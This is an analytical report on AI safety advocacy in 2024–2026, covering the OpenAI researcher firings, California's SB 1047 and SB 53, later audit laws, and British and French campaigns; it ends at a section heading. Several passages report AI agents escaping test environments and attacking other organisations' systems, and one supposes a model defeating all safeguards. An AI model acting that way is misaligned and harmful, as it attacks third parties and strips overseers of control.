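Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak had recently posted that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR but gave no details, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

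OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. It says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The researchers say they worked with outside organisations in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

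Whatever the reason, the firings may discourage other employees from talking to independent evaluators. If they do, OpenAI will have weakened the link between insiders and outsiders without changing its formal policy on speaking out. The whistleblower laws described above might not protect employees who talk to METR, since it is neither a regulator nor a manager.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers and to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They cited the firings and the two employees' earlier warnings, which OpenAI had left out of its August reply to Casar. They gave the company until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, but could not force Altman to answer because their party was in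 the minority in the House.

Under the October 2025 terms, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. The fired researchers addressed their letter to it, among other OpenAI bodies. The company's research leaders, rather than the committee, replied publicly the next day, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They stood by the dismissals but agreed with the researchers that the industry must preserve the ability to monitor frontier models. They also promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks, though OpenAI had already committed, before the firings, to embedding such assessors.

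## California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

In the disputes at Google and OpenAI, employees and campaigners mostly tried to influence a company, but in California they tried to influence a legislature and a governor, the setting most lobbying research describes. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. The two bills make an unusually close comparison because they involved the same senator, governor and main companies.

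Wiener was an insider on these bills, as was anyone whose advice he or Newsom trusted, including some company lobbyists. AI company employees who wrote to Newsom were outsiders to his decision.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model, according to Lovely's *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024). Their developers would have had to write a plan for preventing catastrophes, called a safety and security protocol, and give "reasonable assurance" that the models wouldn't cause one. The bill defined a catastrophe as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

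Developers would have submitted these plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have had to hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down in an emergency. The bill would have protected employees who spoke up about risks.

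Supporters thought SB 1047 was modest. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that companies wouldn't need a licence. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) led a business coalition that asked Newsom for a veto, objecting to "unrealistic guarantees", shutdown mandates and liability for companies that had done nothing wrong.

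### What the companies asked for

SB 1047 passed the state Senate almost unopposed, and the companies concentrated on the Assembly and the governor. Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It proposed that companies write their own safety plans and share liability if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener welcomed most of Anthropic's suggestions but was reluctant to give up early enforcement altogether.

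In mid-August the Assembly's appropriations committee dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, from the bill and changed the standard developers had to meet to "reasonable care". It also narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, though the attorney general could still ask a court to act. Audits remained compulsory, but a company could ignore an auditor's recommendations. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) judged the new version "halfway" between the original and its own proposal. It still disliked the customer checks required of cloud providers, and the whistleblower protections, which it called "overly expansive".

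Anthropic concluded in a letter that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added that it wasn't certain. The letter is the best record of what company insiders contributed to the text, but Anthropic was judging its own influence, and other critics were pressing for changes at the same time.

OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day, telling Wiener that weapons risks were a matter for federal agencies and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation (OpenAI, 2024). Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Google objected too, as did more than 130 startup founders in a joint letter.

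| Company | Position on SB 1047, August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leaned in favour after the amendments, without a clear endorsement |
| OpenAI | Opposed, preferring federal rules |
| Google | Opposed |
| Meta | Opposed |
| Microsoft | Officially neutral, preferring a national law |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, supported the bill |

The table makes Anthropic look more separate from its rivals than it was. Like OpenAI and Google, it belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill.

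Wiener gave up a good deal of the bill's content in the amendments, which won hesitant support from one company but didn't end the opposition. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a stake in OpenAI, had campaigned against the bill in open letters and newspaper articles. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had encouraged Newsom to veto it. After the committee vote, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the bill had changed substantially but still found "substantial problems" with its construction.

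### Employees who contradicted their employers

On 9 September 2024, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting SB 1047. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill.

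The best-known signatories took less of a risk. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Jan Leike had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, whose chief executive had already written that the bill was probably worth having. Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose founder supported the bill.

Legislators never had to weigh this statement, because both houses had already passed the bill. Before voting, they could have read Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in which two former OpenAI employees accused the company of choosing to "fearmonger" and contrasted it with Anthropic. They could also have read Lovely's article, in which an anonymous researcher at a leading company reported that safety colleagues seemed "broadly supportive" of the bill and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". When the bill's sponsors later offered journalists interviews with people from the industry, the three they named had all left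 OpenAI.

Employees' support for such rules tells a decision-maker more than their companies' opposition does. Companies tend to oppose rules that cost them money, whether or not the rules are workable, so their opposition is weak evidence. Employees who own shares also have some reason to oppose the rules, which makes their support more informative. But organisers were choosing from a workforce of thousands and might have found 120 supporters even if most employees disagreed.

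As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a governor thinks there is a 50% chance that the testing duty is workable. If organisers could find 120 signatories 90% of the time when it is workable and 60% of the time when it isn't, the letter should raise her estimate only to 60%. If they could find them just 10% of the time when the duty isn't workable, her estimate should rise to 90%. The share of staff who sign therefore matters a lot, and the letter's signatories, about 120 people including some who had already left, were a small part of these companies' workforce.

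### The campaign and the veto

Three outside groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 1047. Their joint release after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), listed supporters including unions, more than 180 artists, over 70 academics and more than 100 youth leaders. Over 4,000 people called the governor's office in September, and over 7,000 signed a petition.

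The sponsors also claimed the support of 77% of California voters. This figure is their own, and a poll of support doesn't measure how much voters care about the issue. The calls are a better guide to that, and they came from about one in 10,000 Californians, too few to make a governor fear for his career.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that the bill's focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules didn't depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe and that California might have to act alone if Congress didn't. But he wanted rules based on more evidence, and mentioned risk guidance that the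 US AI Safety Institute was preparing.

Newsom didn't mention the employees' statement, but he began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Wiener complained that Newsom contradicted himself by faulting the bill for doing both too little and too much. thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the safeguards consisted mostly of having a safety policy, publishing it and following it.

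Wiener added that he would have welcomed this input "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes". If that is right, the campaign had an insider in the Senate but nobody who could learn the governor's objections before the bill reached him. Anthropic wrote to Newsom in August and addressed some of the worries about innovation, but the company had interests of its own.

### How SB 53 differed

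Newsom set up a working group on frontier AI in September 2024, after the veto. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had published an article against SB 1047. Wiener drew on the group's work for SB 53 and presented the bill as a way to write the companies' voluntary commitments into law, according to the California State Senate. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in early September 2025, and Newsom signed it about three weeks later.

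| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers submit it to the attorney general | Developers publish it |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Emergency shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | Not required |
| Liability for catastrophes | Clearer legal liability | No equivalent provision |
| Definition of a catastrophe | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | At least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or over $1 billion in damage or theft |
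| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 requires transparency rather than regulatory control, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but only if someone dies or is injured or a catastrophic risk becomes real. They might not have to report a model that escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's computers. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after the industry lobbied them.

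The final law was weaker in one respect than what Anthropic had recommended. In its 2024 letter, the company warned that transparency alone would let a developer publish a feeble plan and face only public disapproval. It listed liability, private regulators and insurance rules as possible ways to strengthen incentives. SB 53 has no liability for catastrophes, so Anthropic endorsed less than it had called essential a year earlier. Its preferences therefore can't explain everything the bill lost.

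Anthropic had a commercial reason to want some law. It already had a safety plan, and it complained in 2024 that some companies had none and that nothing stopped others from making misleading statements about theirs. A law that binds everyone reduces the competitive disadvantage of conceding alone. Wiener made the same argument, writing that SB 53 would "establish a level playing field".

### Why one bill passed and the other didn't

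The duties in the bill, the governor's advisers, Anthropic's position and the situation in Washington all changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. With only two cases, nobody can measure the effect of each change, but some explanations fit the details better than others.

The simplest explanation, which Newsom's behaviour supports, is that SB 53 required less. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, yet he signed SB 53, which also applies to large developers. The size threshold therefore probably wasn't the main obstacle in 2024, unless his experts had since persuaded him that it was reasonable. The bigger difference is the liability and shutdown duties in SB 1047 that the Chamber's coalition had attacked.

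The politics had also changed. In 2024, an election year, senior members of Newsom's own party publicly opposed SB 1047, and he could still point to a federal effort under President Biden. By September 2025, President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order, and Republicans in Congress had tried to override state AI laws. Signing SB 53 let Newsom, a Democrat with national ambitions, show that he would act where Washington hadn't. He drew that contrast openly in 2026, but that this motivated him in 2025 is an inference.

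Federal inaction explains only part of the difference, because Congress hadn't regulated frontier AI in 2024 either, as Newsom knew. A change in politics also doesn't explain why SB 53 was so narrow, since Newsom might have signed a stronger bill in 2025 but Wiener didn't send him one.

The case for complementarity depends on the working group. The campaign got SB 1047 to Newsom's desk with broad support, and when he vetoed it he promised to find a better approach. The group he appointed gave expert insiders the access that Wiener seems to have lacked in 2024, and their work gave Newsom a basis for signing Wiener's next bill, SB 53. If this account is right, the insiders were able to contribute because outside pressure had created a position for them.

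The order of events fits, and Newsom acknowledged in his veto message that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation". But he had already ordered state agencies to study AI risks in September 2023, before SB 1047 existed, so he might have commissioned another expert review without a campaign. The months between that order and the bill are also the closest California came to having official experts but no campaign for a frontier law. No binding duty on developers resulted, which mildly favours complementarity, though a few months is too short to show much.

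There is less evidence that company employees added anything. Their statement came too late to change the text of SB 1047 and didn't prevent the veto. SB 53 protected whistleblowers, but SB 1047 had already included that idea before the statement appeared.

### Whether company support bought the law

In Wolton's model, a politician who fears an expensive campaign scales back her bill until her opponents would rather accept it than fight. SB 53 fits this pattern well. The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 fit it only in part, because Wiener scaled the bill back, but not enough for OpenAI, Meta and the investors to leave it alone. If Newsom expected the burden of defending the bill against them to fall on him, a veto was easier.

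But Wolton's model treats the opponents as one group, while frontier AI companies disagreed with each other, which made an endorsement useful in a way the model doesn't include. Legislators can't easily check whether a safety duty is practical, so they learn something when a company that must obey it says it can. In 2024 Anthropic described SB 1047 as a "feasible compliance burden". This was valuable testimony, but Anthropic's doubts about the rest of the bill gave Newsom little political cover for signing it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed all of SB 53.

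SB 1047, which was vetoed, had a hesitant letter from one frontier company, and SB 53, which was signed, had a clear endorsement. This could mean that company support is a condition of passage, but the same pattern would appear if companies simply endorse bills that are already light enough to pass. Separating these explanations would require a light bill that every frontier company opposed or a strict one that at least one fully endorsed.

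Suppose, for illustration, that SB 53 provides 40% of SB 1047's safety benefit and had a 90% chance of becoming law in 2025. Its expected benefit was then 36% of what SB 1047 would have provided if enacted. Bringing back the stronger bill would have been the better choice only if it had more than a 36% chance of becoming law, which would have been optimistic straight after a veto by the same governor. Someone who thinks SB 53 provides only 10% of the benefit would prefer the stronger bill if its chance were above 9%. Supporters of AI regulation can therefore agree on each bill's chances and still disagree about the compromise, because they disagree about how much audits and liability add to safety.

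A small law could also have a hidden cost, if legislators treat the problem as solved. Events in 2026 are evidence against that.

### The 2026 bills and the return of the vetoed duties

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for verification organisations that can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). From 2029, an auditor must register before carrying out an audit required for compliance with state law. Neither law requires companies to have an audit, but an audit can help a company limit its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

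OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Two years earlier, the company had told Wiener to leave frontier models to the federal government. In 2026 it still wanted Congress to set mandatory national requirements but no longer treated state rules as an obstacle. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the bills because it feared that California's standards would diverge from national and international ones. Once again, a frontier company supported a light law that the wider software industry opposed.

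On 18 September, Newsom then went further than any company endorsement required, ordering state agencies to recommend outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks on their safety plans, a shutdown mechanism and wider incident reporting. He had vetoed several of these requirements in 2024. Wiener said he was "glad to see the strong AI safety framework I laid out in 2024" still guiding policy.

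Jefferson Public Radio attributes the change to public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's chief executive had also called for a slowdown that month. No one could have predicted the timing from the 2024 campaign or the employees' statement, and neither explains it. The earlier insiders and campaigners did supply provisions that lawyers, companies and opponents had already argued over. Public attention faded after the veto, but the provisions were still available when attention returned.

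Newsom's expert panel published its recommendations on 18 November. They would require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also wanted the state to be able to cap the use of AI to develop more advanced AI. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down from 15 days, and whistleblower protections would cover contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

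The proposals address a weakness of partial insiders. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, so that auditors could criticize a company without worrying about losing the next contract. Auditors could then give legislators and the public information that neither an employee nor a protester can safely provide.

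AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign, urged Newsom to call legislators back immediately to pass the panel's recommendations. It also wanted an immediate cap on automated AI research, which the panel had advised against. That demand may make the panel's recommendations look moderate, as a positive radical flank effect would predict, or it may give opponents an excuse to attack both. Newsom had left open the possibility of a special session in September, saying the state had to do "a lot more in the absence of federal leadership", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Legislators were due back on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January, so most of the decisions will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra.

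## Private briefings and public campaigns in Paris and London

When SB 1047 reached Newsom, its supporters had thousands of callers but apparently nobody who could find out his objections in time. Two European organisations each specialise in one of these kinds of influence. CeSIA, in Paris, privately advises the few officials who shape French AI policy. ControlAI, in London, campaigns in public and has briefed more than 150 legislators by its own count. Neither works for an AI company, so their staff don't have the conflicts of interest over pay and shares that company insiders have. A third group, PauseAI UK, protests against the companies themselves.

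### Advising a handful of officials

Charbel-Raphael, CeSIA's co-founder, used to arrive with prepared talking points and deliver them whatever the official needed, an approach he calls the bazooka. He now tries to be useful first. He finds out what an official is working on that month, sends a short note about it and makes introductions, even if the subject isn't his main concern. Weeks or months later, the official may call him about a subject that is his main concern, and by then she trusts him enough to listen.

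He thinks blunt briefings can work on a parliament, where an advocate has hundreds of chances. In the French executive, perhaps three or four people matter for AI, and they all know each other. Suppose a blunt briefing offends 30% of the people who hear it (an invented figure). An advocate who briefs 300 legislators would still have about 210 to work with. One who briefs four officials would have a 76% chance of offending at least one, who could then warn the others.

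The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has a reporting framework, a list of questions about risk management that companies answer publicly. Charbel-Raphael says CeSIA got questions added about whistleblower protection and about the point at which a model's risks become unreasonable. He also claims some credit for UNESCO's draft on AI red lines, meaning things AI should never do or be used for. CeSIA also does public work, such as a poll in which French respondents favoured red lines by nine to one.

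These texts can be checked, but they don't bind companies, and officials might have written something similar without CeSIA. Charbel-Raphael partly measures success by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite what they were already willing to say. A high count could therefore mean that officials have shaped CeSIA's advice, rather than the reverse.

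### Counting lawmakers

ControlAI began briefing British lawmakers in late 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. It asks them to sign a statement saying that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful systems. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About three staff held more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the lawmakers they met who weren't already supporters signed afterwards.

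lgonza and a co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some of its staff helped to found. They call the campaign one of the fastest in recent British politics. That depends on including the devolved legislators, whom the Westminster campaigns in their comparison didn't count. The table leaves them out.

| Campaign | Westminster supporters | Time | Per year | What followed |
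|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 | 16 months | 70 | Two Lords debates and a proposed amendment |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | Support for its own bill |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | Contributed to constitutional change, in lgonza's view |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI has been fast for a small team with an unfamiliar subject, but it isn't the fastest. The Big Ask got a climate bill into the government's programme within 18 months, with about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The commitments also differ, since the MPs who supported the Big Ask only signed a parliamentary motion.

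ControlAI's British subscribers have sent politicians over 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits those emails with only five to ten signatures. Staff briefings won nearly all the rest. Calling ControlAI an outsider group is therefore misleading, because most of its measurable success comes from private meetings, although the legislators' support is public. The emails may have made some MPs more willing to accept a meeting, but nobody has measured that.

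Some signatories have since acted in Parliament. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with ControlAI's help. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The government later rejected such a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

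On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban any AI system able to cause serious damage to British security by neutralising or evading the authorities (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Because this definition depends on what a system can do, regulators may not know that a system qualifies until somebody has built it. The bill therefore also covers "precursors", the resources that could contribute to building one.

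Sobel's is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law because Parliament has little time for it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers left room for narrower measures on national security risks.

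ControlAI has clearly put the subject on Parliament's agenda. In November 2026 Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed its statement, was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI, reportedly the first in the Commons (Davies 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). MPs had already debated AI safety in December 2025, but in Westminster Hall, a secondary Commons debating chamber where they can't vote on the topic. The campaign had not changed any law by the start of December 2026.

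### PauseAI UK and Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK has put more of its effort into private politics. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. A year earlier, at an AI summit in Seoul, Google had promised to be open about how it assessed the risks of such models. Google published a short report in April. In June PauseAI UK protested outside Google DeepMind's London offices, and in August 60 British parliamentarians signed the group's open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise.

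The protest can't have led Google to publish the April report, which was already out. At most it could make Google publish reports on later models sooner. If Google did so, criticism from researchers and SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, would be plausible rival explanations.

The letter shows that a protest group can also recruit legislators, but the protests have been small. According to Transformer, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said on a podcast that people who truly understand AI safety tend not to like protesting. Michael Trazzi chose a hunger strike partly because a brief PauseAI protest he had attended seemed too easy for a company to ignore.

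### What changed the prime minister's mind

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees, that humans must remain in control of AI. He proposed four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI a force for good. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on them. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

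The announcement included no bill on frontier AI. The government plans to pass its cyber security bill, which would protect essential services from attack but wouldn't restrict how companies build models. It wants international agreement before any dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). ControlAI's signatories had asked for binding regulation, but the government chose a diplomatic campaign.

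Burnham gave his reasons in an exchange published by Liam Byrne, one of the MPs on the committee (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, conversations with AI companies, and other leaders. The institute had warned him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Days earlier, an attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline.

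The timing also suggests that events and official advice, rather than the number of signatures, changed the government's position. ControlAI had already passed 100 parliamentary supporters by December 2025. That month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and pointed to the institute's work on the evidence. Support then grew only a little, to 125 by May and slightly more by the end of July. The government's position changed far more between July and November, as AI agents broke into other companies' systems and the institute grew more worried.

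Campaigners may have had more influence on an earlier decision. Burnham gave his AI minister a place at cabinet when he took office, and LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that he told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to do it. He now credits Narayan with raising everyone's understanding of the subject. He didn't say who persuaded him, and people outside ControlAI also had reasons to want a senior AI minister.

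It is also hard to credit ControlAI with the G20 plan. Sobel had argued that AI safety must be part of Britain's presidency, but Byrne's committee, the institute and some company leaders were also calling for action. The institute is the insider whose influence is easiest to trace, and Rishi Sunak's government set it up in 2023, before ControlAI had briefed anyone in Parliament.

### The dispute among advocates

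Elmore argued in 2023 that AI safety advocates were using only half of the available tactics. The other half had seemed pointless while the public had never heard of the problem. She drew on animal welfare, where the Humane League both negotiates with food companies and protests against them. Those companies also know that a more radical group, Direct Action Everywhere, might break into a farm at night and film the animals. Baron makes the same argument about Stryker and PrivacyPlus in the case of personal data.

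For AI, she predicted that strong public pressure would make companies seek out independent evaluators, who would no longer have to worry about losing access. Companies did promise evaluators more access in 2026, but only after the Hugging Face breach, which explains the change at least as well as public pressure does.

Elmore also thinks insiders confuse the public, because people find it hard to believe that a technology is dangerous when worried experts help to build it. If she is right, safety staff reduce the pressure on their employer, as in the reassurance case in the worked example. She concedes that public campaigns are also risky, because if a divisive politician adopted the slogan "Pause AI", his opponents might turn against the idea overnight. Researcher Anton Leicht fears that protesters who look like cranks could discredit moderate safety groups.

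Charbel-Raphael mainly complains that outsiders aim for a moratorium and overlook easier measures, such as mandatory incident reporting, that could pass now. ControlAI only partly fits this description. Its statement asks for binding regulation in general terms, and its cyber amendment was much narrower than a ban. But its founder Andrea Miotti rejects half-measures in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk*, arguing that slowing down alone would do nothing to remove the threat.

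Their disagreement depends partly on the technical question of whether several imperfect safeguards add up to a good one. Suppose a country has four safeguards, such as testing, audits, incident reporting and liability, and each fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together only 0.16% of the time. A fifth safeguard with the same failure rate cuts that to about 0.03%, so even an easily won safeguard is valuable. But if there is also a 5% chance that a model can defeat every safeguard at once, the chance of total failure is about 5.15%, and the fifth safeguard lowers it only to 5.03%.

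Anyone who believes the second set of numbers will see little point in another reporting rule. Charbel-Raphael accepts that the failures may be linked, particularly those of technical safeguards. His best reply is that some safeguards also produce evidence. If one detects a model misbehaving, politicians may become willing to do much more. The institute's letter to Burnham shows how this could work. Officials gathered evidence privately, and the government then published their warning for campaigners and voters to use.

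The reader who doubted CeSIA's share in French policy also objects that private work has no way to correct mistakes. Nobody outside the room sees bad advice, so it draws no criticism and doesn't hurt the adviser's reputation. In a small circle, one group's poor advice could also make officials stop listening to everyone else in the field. An adviser who wants to stay trusted may avoid raising anything unwelcome. Alfour's point about citations supports this, because an adviser who counts them is rewarded for staying within accepted opinion.

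ControlAI's record is easier to check, as the comparison with the People's Pledge shows. But officials would probably say less if they expected their advisers to publish every exchange. The reader favours one compromise, in which advisers are open about what they believe and why, even if particular conversations stay private.

Charbel-Raphael partly agrees with a colleague who told him that outside pressure may have created the conditions for insiders' successes. He says English-language press coverage of AI risk made it easier to gain access in many cases, though somebody still had to use that access. More specifically, he can cite his poll to tell an adviser that a measure carries no political risk because the public supports it. The poll is of little use unless somebody can bring it to the adviser, and the request is weaker without it. This is a plausible form of complementarity, but he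 doesn't name a French decision that changed because of it.

### Does the constitution decide?

Charbel-Raphael thinks the right strategy depends on the country. A British prime minister comes from Parliament and needs its support, so briefing enough MPs could eventually force a government to act. French voters elect their president directly, and the president appoints the prime minister. The EU's AI Act has also moved much of the lawmaking from France to the EU. In France, he would rather spend time on two or three people in the executive, but says that with three times the staff he would put a third of them on parliamentary work.

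Britain's experience only partly supports this. Burnham explained his change of position mainly by what his own officials and company leaders had told him. Companies seem to have understood that power lies with ministers. Between late 2024 and late 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings with AI companies and their allies, compared with about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza. These figures don't measure overall effort, because ControlAI focuses on backbenchers. But roughly half of its 93 Westminster supporters sit in the Commons. They make up only about 7% of MPs, too few to threaten a government with a secure majority.

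Support in a legislature can last longer than access to an executive. ControlAI had briefed Keir Starmer's office by May 2026, but Burnham replaced him as prime minister in July. ControlAI's supporters in Parliament kept their seats. CeSIA could lose most of its contacts after France's presidential election in 2027. Legislators lose their seats too, and the Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 at Britain's 2024 election. ControlAI is partly protected from such losses because its supporters come from several parties.

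A constitution therefore seems to affect who counts as an insider more than whether insiders need outsiders. In California, the governor vetoed SB 1047 after legislators passed it, much as a British government can block Sobel's bill by giving it no parliamentary time. Campaigners in both places had allies in official positions, but the person who made the final decision was not one of them.

Burnham's decision to seek international agreement first moves the question further from MPs. Officials from about twenty governments, rather than any parliament, will negotiate the Manchester Compact, which suits CeSIA's methods better than ControlAI's. International negotiation also gives the United States a say, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Charbel-Raphael concedes that if Washington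 refuses to engage through the end of 2028, much of CeSIA's strategy will have to wait.

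## Federal pre-emption of state AI laws and the 2026 midterm elections

Congress can pre-empt state laws like California's SB 53, meaning that a federal rule displaces state laws on the same subject. The AI industry's allies in Washington have tried repeatedly to get such a rule since 2025, and the issue was still unresolved when Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026. AI company founders and investors funded two rival campaign networks in that election. The election is a good test of how salient AI is to voters, because they had to weigh it against every other issue.

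### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the amendment. Fewer senators probably opposed the moratorium than voted against it, since those who could see it would lose had little reason to defend it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again by November.

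The White House then took the lead. The table draws on that article and on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | Senate removed it |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and denying some broadband grants to states with "onerous" ones | In force |
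| March 2026 | White House framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws | Its authors introduced a separate bill in July |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | No final effect on state laws |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties on frontier developers in three areas | Its Democratic author is rewriting it to spare stronger state laws |

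Congress had enacted none of this, but the administration still got some of what it wanted. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

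xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement before any court ruled. Colorado might have rewritten its law anyway, but the threat of a lawsuit, like a verdict, can lead a state to give way. By contrast, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

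### Who held Congress back

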